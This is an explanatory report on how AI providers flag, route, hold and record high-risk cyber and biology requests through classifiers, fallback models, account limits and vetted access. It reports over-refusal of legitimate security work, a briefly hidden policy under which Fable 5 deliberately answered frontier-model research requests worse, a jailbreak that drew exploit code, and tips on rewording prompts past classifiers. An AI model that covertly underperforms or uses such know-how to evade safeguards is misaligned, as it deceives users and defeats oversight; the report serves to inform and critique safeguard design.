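# Routing and recording high-risk requests to deployed AI systems

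## How a request is flagged, routed and recorded

Companies that offer large AI models to the public screen the requests people make. For most subjects, the screening has no visible effect. In a few areas, chiefly offensive cybersecurity and biology, the provider may refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model, hold the answer while a second system checks it, or answer it only for vetted customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, both screen requests this way, but they handle flagged requests differently.

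The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful work. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code" in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A user might ask this to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Biology has the same problem. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom, as Anthropic points out in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The wording of a request is little help in judging the user's intent, because people with harmful aims can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

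Providers write one rule for each request class, a category of requests such as toxicology or exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic lists four restricted areas in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*: offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Rules can also differ within one subject. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which covers two less capable model families, Anthropic separates "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic blocks both by default, but approved defenders can get the block on high risk dual use lifted.

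### Scores, thresholds and errors

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model's answer, that scores requests and responses for signs of a restricted class. A score above the threshold set by the provider is a flag, which triggers different handling. Routing is the choice of which path the request then takes. Fable 5's classifiers cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

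The classifier errs when it flags a legitimate request (a false positive) or misses a restricted one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold catches more restricted requests but also stops more legitimate ones, so where to set it depends on how bad each error would be. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it believed misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted that many harmless questions would be blocked as part of what it calls a safety margin.

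Besides adjusting the threshold, a provider can change the classifier itself. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's own testing, biology requests diverted from Fable 5 fell by about 85%, while the classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement gives no miss rate for that content, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

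### One request and its possible outcomes

A security engineer might ask an AI assistant to turn an outside researcher's published report of a software flaw into a working test to run against the engineer's own company server. An intruder could send the same request word for word. Ownership of the server and permission to test it distinguish the engineer from the intruder, but the text of the request does not reliably establish either.

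If the score stays under the threshold, the assistant answers normally, and any stored record looks like an ordinary exchange. A high-risk request that the classifier misses leaves the same kind of record, so finding it requires reviewing stored conversations. Anthropic does this with offline monitors. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these can be more accurate than live classifiers because they have looser limits on time and computing power, but they run too late to stop the answer. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic required all traffic on models of that class to be stored for 30 days and promised to log all human access to the data.

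A block stops the answer and returns a notice or an error. Software that calls Fable 5 through the developer API receives a response with a stop reason unless the developer has configured something else. OpenAI returns the error code cyber_policy, which it explains in *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for customers with zero data retention, under which, with narrow exceptions, the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing. This is probably because a provider that stores little or nothing has to act immediately. Users may get little explanation for a block. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a message from Anthropic's coding tool that cited the usage policy, named the cyber restrictions and linked to an application form, but did not indicate which passage had triggered the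 block.

In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 defaults to fallback, which means a less capable model answers a flagged request. The engineer sees a notice of the switch, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. Flagged offensive cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also blocks vulnerability exploitation by default on Opus models, so the engineer may well be blocked again. The conversation would then contain traces of two decisions, each made by a different set of safeguards.

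OpenAI usually responds with a further check on the same model. For its GPT-5.6 models, which come in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the response falls in a forbidden category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that on Sol and Terra, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway. The answer then either continues or a notice appears saying the content can't be shown. Codex also offers a retry on Luna, the least capable of the three. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, someone who disputes the result should send OpenAI the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. That list is a fair guide to what the customer's side of the log contains.

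If the engineer sends such requests all week, OpenAI may limit the account. It bases this decision on a pattern of requests, whereas the other outcomes so far depend on a single exchange. OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from the account to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. On the API, it may suspend access to the model. If the organisation using the API attaches a stable code to each of its users, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier, OpenAI can suspend the engineer alone, after human review and warnings. Without that identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. Anyone checking such a decision afterwards would need the earlier flags as well as the last one.

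The remaining outcome is human approval, where a person decides before the provider allows something. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's October 2026 terms for security professionals, lists validating exploits as work that may need approval. The lowest tier covers validating vulnerabilities and has a two-day target for decisions. The next tier covers exploit development and has a two-week target, which Anthropic was missing because of demand. A working test for a known flaw seems to involve both, so it is less clear which tier the engineer needs. Approval leaves a record containing an application, proof of identity, a description of the work and the decision. The decision is tied to one organisation's account, so the engineer will be blocked again when signed in from a personal account.

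The customer can see most of these traces. A decision record is a fuller, stored entry showing what the classifier flagged, under which rule and version, what the provider did and who decided. A notice or request ID may help someone find that entry but cannot replace it.

### Why trained refusals were not enough

Providers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests. For Anthropic's models before May 2025, the baseline protections included training to refuse such requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to disregard its limits, can defeat this training. Experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would add to the risk of these weapons mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. On that view, a universal jailbreak, which works reliably on question after question, matters far more than a single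 leaked fact. If the provider also uses a separate classifier, an attacker has to defeat two systems at every step.

OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's refusals so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. In tests of refusals alone, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided an unsafe answer on 94.3% of severe biology prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones, slightly worse than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 95.8% and 92.6%. About one severe prompt in 18 drew an unsafe answer from Sol. The prompts came partly from deliberate attacks, so these figures don't measure failure rates in everyday traffic.

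According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons from summer 2025 onwards, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI had introduced extra checks with GPT-5 that summer, so the episode is evidence against the safeguards as a whole, not the trained refusals alone.

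Classifiers also have a practical advantage, because a provider can loosen them for one customer without changing the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable is available to the general public, and vetted users can get Mythos. Developers still use trained refusals, and OpenAI has since made them adjustable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI's systems have flagged as potentially high risk.

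These measures became pressing because models grew more capable. In May 2025 Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, though not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, gives Sol a score of 68% on questions about niche biology that only a handful of specialists could answer, about nine points above GPT-5.5. These questions test knowledge, and laboratory work requires much more than that.

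The change came faster in cybersecurity. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Eight weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical. It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, needed no step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened targets and devise attacks that used them.

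### From the first classifiers to autumn 2026

- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with live classifiers on requests and responses, aimed at first only at biological weapons.
- Summer 2025: with GPT-5, OpenAI starts sorting requests by risk. Organisations that repeatedly reach high levels get errors and a warning email, and lose access to the model if the requests go on, usually for seven days.
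- February 2026: OpenAI opens Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Trusted access means that vetted people or organisations get looser safeguards or a more capable model.
- April to June 2026: Anthropic first confines Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 9 it releases Fable 5 to everyone, with fallback, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions.
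- July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 with held responses and account-wide checks. Its safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, by the company's count.
- September and October 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks exploit creation for ordinary users, as reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI had planned to open advanced cyber work first to testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its trusted access programme. On October 6 Anthropic divides its own programme into three tiers.

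### Where the positions divide

People who accept that some screening is necessary still disagree about what should happen to the engineer. Supporters of fallback would answer a flagged request with a weaker model. Supporters of extra checks would keep the stronger model and add scrutiny, which could go as far as limiting the account. A third group would focus less on the request and more on who is asking, using verified identity and human approval. Critics of all three designs argue that the safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers.

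Much of the disagreement is about how accurately, cheaply and quickly a classifier can tell misuse from legitimate work, what a record must contain for someone to check a decision later, and who should hold that record when some customers want the provider to store nothing.

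## The case for answering flagged requests with a less capable model

Anthropic's argument for fallback starts with how long it takes to build a classifier that can tell a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker. Developers have to write detailed rules, produce training examples and test the classifier against people trying to get around it. A crude classifier that flags nearly everything in biology is ready much sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for the better one would have delayed general access to Claude Fable 5 by "weeks or months". The delay would have affected everyone, including programmers and analysts who never ask about biology.

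A crude classifier flags many harmless requests, and Anthropic relies on the fallback to make these false positives tolerable. The burden on legitimate users is roughly the number of false positives multiplied by the inconvenience of each. A better classifier would reduce the number, while a fallback makes each one less inconvenient because the user gets an answer from the company's next-best model instead of an error message. In its launch post, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

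Anthropic had already tried holding back a model, Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic describes its performance in the great majority of sessions as effectively that of Mythos 5, the restricted model.

The case for this approach depends on the fallback model being too weak to help an attacker much but strong enough to be useful. These requirements conflict, and Anthropic's choice of models meets them better in biology than in cybersecurity.

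### What happens to a flagged request

When one of Fable's classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the app notifies the user that it is switching models and reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's help article, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The app may later return to Opus, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

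Users can turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry on Fable or send it to a weaker model.

The fallback model and the billing both depend on the request class. The table gives the rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Request class | Where a flagged request goes | Charged if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
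| Offensive cybersecurity (exploits, malware, attack tools) | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry (virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design) | Opus 5; Opus 4.8 at launch | Yes |
| Frontier model development (for example, infrastructure for training across many machines) | Opus 4.8, as announced in June 2026 | Yes |
| Distillation, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 at launch; for reasoning extraction, developers now get no recommended fallback | Yes |

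Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. A developer with no such aim can still trip the classifier for distillation by asking for a "reasoning" field in structured output. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, advises changing the prompt in such cases, because no other model will be offered.

On Anthropic's API, fallback is off until the developer sets it up. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can let the API choose the fallback model for each category, an option still in beta, or name up to three models to try in order. Only a classifier block triggers the fallback, although refusals by the main model carry the same stop reason.

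These refusals are easy to overlook because they carry the same web status code as a successful request, so a monitoring system that counts errors will not detect them. If an agent hands parts of a job to subagents, each of their calls also needs its own fallback setting. The API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, so Anthropic tells developers to set their limits on that model according to the number of refusals they expect.

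Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the user receives no text. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who sends thousands of test prompts then has to pay for them. As of September 2026, it charges only in the classes where it measures the fewest false positives, though a biologist whose request is wrongly flagged still pays for the refusal. Cybersecurity is not one of those classes, which suggests that the cyber classifier produces more false positives than the biology one, but Anthropic gives no rate for either.

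If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the class. The customer also pays for the fallback answer, at the weaker model's rates. The weaker model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning, whereas Fable could reuse stored work. Anthropic gives most customers a credit for this reprocessing.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The published fallback rules name only Fable 5 and 5.1, for which Anthropic's *Fallback credit* permits two targets, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Fable 5.2 probably uses the same pair, but it is safer to check the API's list of permitted targets for each model.

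### How often it happens, and to whom

Anthropic's launch post gives an average of under 5% of sessions. Some secondary accounts give 0.05% of queries, which does not appear in the post. The two figures would agree if a session held about a hundred queries and each affected session had a single flag, but Anthropic has not published the number of queries per session or flags per affected session. The session figure is the one to use, though it does not directly measure the share of individual requests.

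Flags are also unevenly distributed, so the average understates their effect on some users. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post the security firm CovertSwarm published the day after the launch, observed that for anyone doing security work "that 5% is the job". Anthropic concedes much of this in its help article, which warns people doing routine security tasks to expect high fallback rates.

Outside testers found the same pattern in June. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results:

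- Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them.
- Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's average. They are closer to what a specialist would have encountered at launch.

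### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into bands that run from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with ambiguous work such as finding vulnerabilities in between. Anthropic chose to draw the classifier's line past the ambiguous band and into the benign range, so that it also stops requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. These requests form the safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

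The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge, and it also limits the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past the classifier's threshold, and with a wide margin, the material just past that threshold is probably harmless.

This idea had an early test when Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then ran the reported tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit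 demonstration. This suggests that the jailbreak had not unlocked capabilities beyond those of the other models.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The first large change to Fable's cyber safeguards therefore increased false positives to block something Anthropic considered routine defensive work.

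The episode also complicates the case for releasing early behind a broad filter. Fable 5 was on general release for three days, then unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic counts the time that a broad classifier saves before launch as a benefit, but repairs after launch used up some of that time.

### The August 2026 biology rewrite

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed what its classifier blocks. The classifier is based on what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules for which content to block and which to allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, taking comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then used the new rules to produce training data for the classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

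Anthropic expected the change to help most with biology teaching, clinicians' work and everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic switched on the update for its own apps and developer platform on August 6. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get it later, so for a time the same question could go to different models depending on where the customer had bought access.

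The 85% figure measures the drop in flags but doesn't show which requests are no longer flagged. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, and 100 of those requests were dual-use or harmful. An 85% cut leaves 150. The new classifier might still flag all 100, plus 50 harmless requests. Or it might flag 60 of them, plus 90 harmless requests, and pass the other 40 to Fable. Anthropic's assurance that the classifier still "generally" fires on such content rules out a collapse in detection, but it fits the first case and perhaps the second. Miss rates for the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful prompts would distinguish the two cases.

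A narrower margin has a second drawback, which that test would not detect. A slight jailbreak that used to reach only harmless material, because the margin was wide, may now reach dual-use material. Anthropic made this argument about cybersecurity, but it should also apply to biology, where its margin has the same design. The August rewrite may still have been a good trade, because the old margin covered even questions about blood tests.

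In September Anthropic also changed its cyber safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents Fable 5.1 as a step towards addressing customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reported 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, which is probably the August result repeated rather than a further cut.

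The 60% drop is hard to interpret without a baseline. If Anthropic measured it against July, part of the drop may only reverse the increase that came with the June classifier. The figure also applies to "some users" and comes without a miss rate. The commercial pressure is clear. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

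### OpenAI's earlier version

OpenAI had used fallback four months before Fable. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it rated High for cybersecurity capability. When a classifier detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, the system sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide for developers, the switch was visible in a product notice and in the model name in the response log. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user resolved the flags through its verification programme or the restriction lapsed.

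That last step makes wrong flags more harmful. A user wrongly flagged on Fable loses access to the stronger model for one conversation by default, while a developer wrongly flagged several times on Codex could lose access to the stronger model for all work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI had warned on launch day that developers and security professionals might be affected "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". Complaints of over-flagging began the same month. The developer guide mentions dozens of reports on Codex's public issue tracker and cites four, one from February and three from April. One user was optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. Another was tidying the interface of a video-downloading tool that used the user's own browser cookies, and a third was doing routine interface work with prompts that had no security content. OpenAI staff replied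 that such reports would help them tune the classifier. The four complaints show that the errors happened but not how often, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests it rerouted.

The guide advises people whose requests are wrongly flagged to state a defensive purpose at the start of the prompt and add a project file saying that all the security code protects the company's own systems. This points to a weakness in the design, because if such statements prevent false flags, they may well also help a dishonest developer avoid being flagged.

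*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* also says that GPT-5.2 refused more security work than the newer model did. Fallback is justified by giving users a useful second answer, but security professionals might get another refusal instead. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was relying mainly on further checks of the same model's answer.

### Restriction without a notice

For its first days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable still answered it itself, but less well than it could have. According to a summary of the launch system card, Anthropic did this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or applying a small piece of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is a different measure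 from the 5% of sessions, which counts visible fallbacks.

The policy was in the 300-plus-page system card, and it caused an outcry when people found it. Anthropic reversed it within two days of the launch. The software developer Simon Willison collected the company's statements, including an apology first given to Wired, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

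Anthropic had a serious argument for keeping the safeguard secret. If users are notified when a safeguard is triggered, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand this probing, and building one that does takes time. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such feedback, so it can be narrower, and Anthropic said this let the company ship it quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic's current help article shows that the problem is real. It says that editing a flagged message and trying again often helps, and an attacker would probe the classifier the same way.

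The claim of few false positives is hard to trust when the people affected cannot know that their requests were flagged. Anthropic asks users to report wrong flags so that it can correct its classifiers, but users cannot report flags they don't see. Someone using Fable to design a training experiment might have received a deliberately worse answer and concluded that the idea was bad. If the switch to Opus 4.8 were labelled, that person would at least know to ask again elsewhere.

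The case for fallback also assumes that users can judge whether the less capable model's answer is good enough, which they can't do if they don't know they are getting it. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this class of restriction entirely, a separate objection that notices don't address. Anthropic has kept this class of restriction and has since extended it to Opus 5.5.

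### How weak and how strong the second model must be

Anthropic has a reasonably clear rule for when a model is weak enough to answer flagged biology requests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 therefore answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8, and can serve as Fable's fallback. When the later Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in biology, Anthropic gave the newer model classifiers like Fable's and made it fall back to Opus 5.

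The fallback model has to stay below a fixed level of danger while the main model keeps improving, so the gap between them in the restricted subjects will probably grow. Opus 5.5 would be a more useful fallback for a biologist than Opus 5, but it is not on Fable's list of permitted targets.

A model can, to some extent, have strong general ability without equally strong dangerous ability, which makes it more useful as a fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a model close to Fable 5 in overall intelligence but behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Part of that gap is deliberate, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch, reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Anthropic still sends Fable's flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. Opus 4.8 also handles Opus 5's own flagged requests for exploits,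 penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and scans of compiled programs.

There is less evidence that Opus 4.8 is weak enough to answer flagged requests safely. Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but it ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result shows how much help an attacker gets from Fable alone, whereas a user with fallback switched on gets help from both models. Opus 4.8 has its own blocks on exploitation, which may well be enough, but confirming that would require testing the two models together.

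In the Amazon case, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which changes little about what an attacker can obtain from them. The switch helps by keeping the attacker from using Fable for later requests.

Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference of almost 38 percentage points is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that the fallback is better than a refusal. Whether the fallback is strong enough depends on who is asking, but Opus is likely to be fine for a student or doctor whose request was flagged by mistake.

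The measured loss is larger on longer tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. A clean comparison would run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, which outside testers did not have.

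People who work in the restricted fields benefit least from fallback. A virologist gets a model that Anthropic thinks cannot do the most advanced work, and an exploit developer may be blocked again. Anthropic's answer for both is a verification programme, so it does not really claim that fallback serves them. The case for fallback is strongest for people in other fields, who got Fable months earlier than they otherwise would have, and for people whose harmless questions were flagged because they came close to a restricted topic.

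### What a switch in mid-task does to repeatable work

If the models switch partway through a long task, the result can contain work from both. If the software is streaming the answer, the fallback model continues from the text so far, but it does not receive the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts over.

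Rerunning a task may not reproduce the switch to the weaker model. After a fallback, the API sends later turns directly to that model for about an hour, but Anthropic describes this as "best-effort" and tells developers that Fable may be tried again at any time. A researcher who resumes a conversation after a break of more than an hour could be back on the stronger model.

Users can mostly find out which model answered a request, but they have to know where to look. The API lists every attempt, with the model and the amount of text it produced. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators found the switch between models recorded in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to work out which model had done each task.

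Testers handle fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis published a blended score, which describes the product customers use. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another with refusals counted as failures. This is more informative because readers can see how much the results depend on the fallback model. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lets users of its testing software name the fallback models when they set up a test. Naming them is safer than accepting Anthropic's default, which can change. The institute's instructions list Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, but Anthropic has since added Opus 5.

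The classifier can change even when the models stay the same. Anthropic replaced the cyber classifier in June and the biology classifier in August, and kept the model name Fable 5 both times. Test results from early June and September could therefore differ even if the prompts, settings and named fallback were identical. The refusal message gives a category and a short explanation but no classifier version, so anyone comparing the two runs would have to infer from the dates which classifier was in use.

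## The case for extra checks and account limits on the same model

Fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model even when the flag is wrong. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has mostly kept flagged requests on the model the user chose and checked them more carefully. The fast classifier that screens all traffic mainly recognises a conversation's subject, so a slower model then judges whether the conversation is harmful. If the answer is harmless, the user still gets it from the stronger model, with only a delay.

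OpenAI also looks at the account's other activity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can build a harmful workflow out of "individually permissible steps" spread over several sessions and products. Even a careful check of each answer could miss such a workflow. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one safeguard than about repeated help, as do the experts Anthropic consulted.

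Account history matters for jailbreaks too. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps. It also means that suspicious requests accumulate on one account. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that anyone determined to jailbreak the model will succeed, and that the actual defensive plan is to catch them through outside monitoring.

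### How much a pattern of flags reveals

Several flagged requests are better evidence of an attacker than one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the classifier flags half of an attacker's requests but only 1% of everyone else's. After one flag, the odds are still about 200 to 1 that the user is innocent. After three flags in a row, the odds are about 12 to 1 that the user is an attacker, because three requests in a row from an ordinary user would all be flagged only one time in a million.

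That calculation assumes that one person's false flags are independent. A penetration tester's false flags share a cause, the tester's job. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of the tester's legitimate requests. An attacker's request is then only 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as the tester's. If attackers are equally rare among people who do this work, the odds that the user is innocent are still about 1,000 to 1 after ten flags in a row.

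So a count of flags is strong evidence about someone with no professional reason to ask about exploits, but it does little to distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI says it uses more than a count. The Astra system card mentions signs of malicious intent, repeated attempts to chain exploits together and a drift towards harmful outcomes. These should separate the two groups better, though a tester with permission to break into a client's network may also chain exploits.

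### From a held answer to checks on every request

OpenAI described the design most fully in a help article from June 2026, before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. Codex shows the user a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and that these can take extra time. The user can wait or retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable. If the user waits, Codex either continues the answer or replaces it with a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently, so users get the less capable model only if they choose it.

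Retrying a request on Luna is an odd option, because Luna does not use the additional checks, yet OpenAI rates it High for both cybersecurity and biological risk, the same as Sol and Terra. Luna has other safeguards, and the High rating covers a wide range of ability, so the retry may well be safe. But the case for it, like the case for fallback, depends on whether the weaker model is weak enough.

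An account's recent flags can put all its requests to Sol or Terra under checks. If the user has one account for Codex and ChatGPT, activity in either product can lead to checks in the other. A developer who spends the day testing exploits in Codex could then wait longer for ChatGPT to answer a question about a holiday.

These account-wide checks have no fixed length. They end once the temporary period has run out and recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria. New activity that looks risky can extend the period. This is a mild penalty for someone who once asked a few strange questions, but a security professional's ordinary work could keep renewing it.

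When content is blocked, the article suggests trying again with a narrower request that states a defensive purpose and leaves out unnecessary exploit details. It doesn't explain whether a second attempt counts towards the account's total of risky requests. If it does, following this advice could add to the problem by prolonging the checks.

By late July, OpenAI had shortened the article and removed both the account-wide checks and the retry on Luna. OpenAI probably had not dropped account-level measures, since the Astra system card still listed extra monitoring and stricter blocking for some accounts in September. The general design has stayed the same since June, though the details may have changed. Astra keeps the two-stage monitor and the classifiers that can pause an answer midway. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models they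 are named after.

### How limits work on the API

When a company builds its own product on OpenAI's models, these safeguards appear as errors in its software. The cybersecurity rules apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical. If suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds", which OpenAI does not specify in its guide, OpenAI may withdraw access to the model while it reviews the activity. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI starts with a milder step, delaying the start of a streamed answer until a check has finished.

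| | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| What an organisation sees | The cyber_policy error while access is withdrawn | An error and a warning email after repeated high-risk requests |
| What the seven days refer to | The length of the limit | The usual time between the warning and the loss of access, if the requests continue |
| What happens to one identified user | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings | A block on all OpenAI models if OpenAI is highly confident of a violation |
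| How to reverse a mistake | Ask support to restore access before the seven days end | OpenAI "cannot currently unblock" an individual user |

In cybersecurity, the seven-day period limits how long a mistaken restriction lasts, even if nobody answers the appeal. In biology, it instead gives the organisation time to find and stop the user responsible, and the guide doesn't specify when access returns.

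Customers with zero data retention face these limits in addition to blocks on individual requests. If a request is blocked while the answer is streaming, the error can arrive partway through, so the customer's software has to handle an incomplete answer. To apply the account thresholds, OpenAI must keep some count of these customers' flags even though it does not keep their prompts.

### One suspicious user among 5,000

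The number of people a limit affects depends on whether the customer sends safety identifiers. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends hashing the user's name or email address, which converts it into a string that does not show the original.

Take a hypothetical company that offers a coding assistant to 5,000 users, one of whom spends a week asking for exploits. Suppose OpenAI applies its cyber limit for the full seven days:

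- Without identifiers, OpenAI may withdraw access from the whole organisation. If everyone uses the assistant daily, the 4,999 other users lose 34,993 days of use between them.
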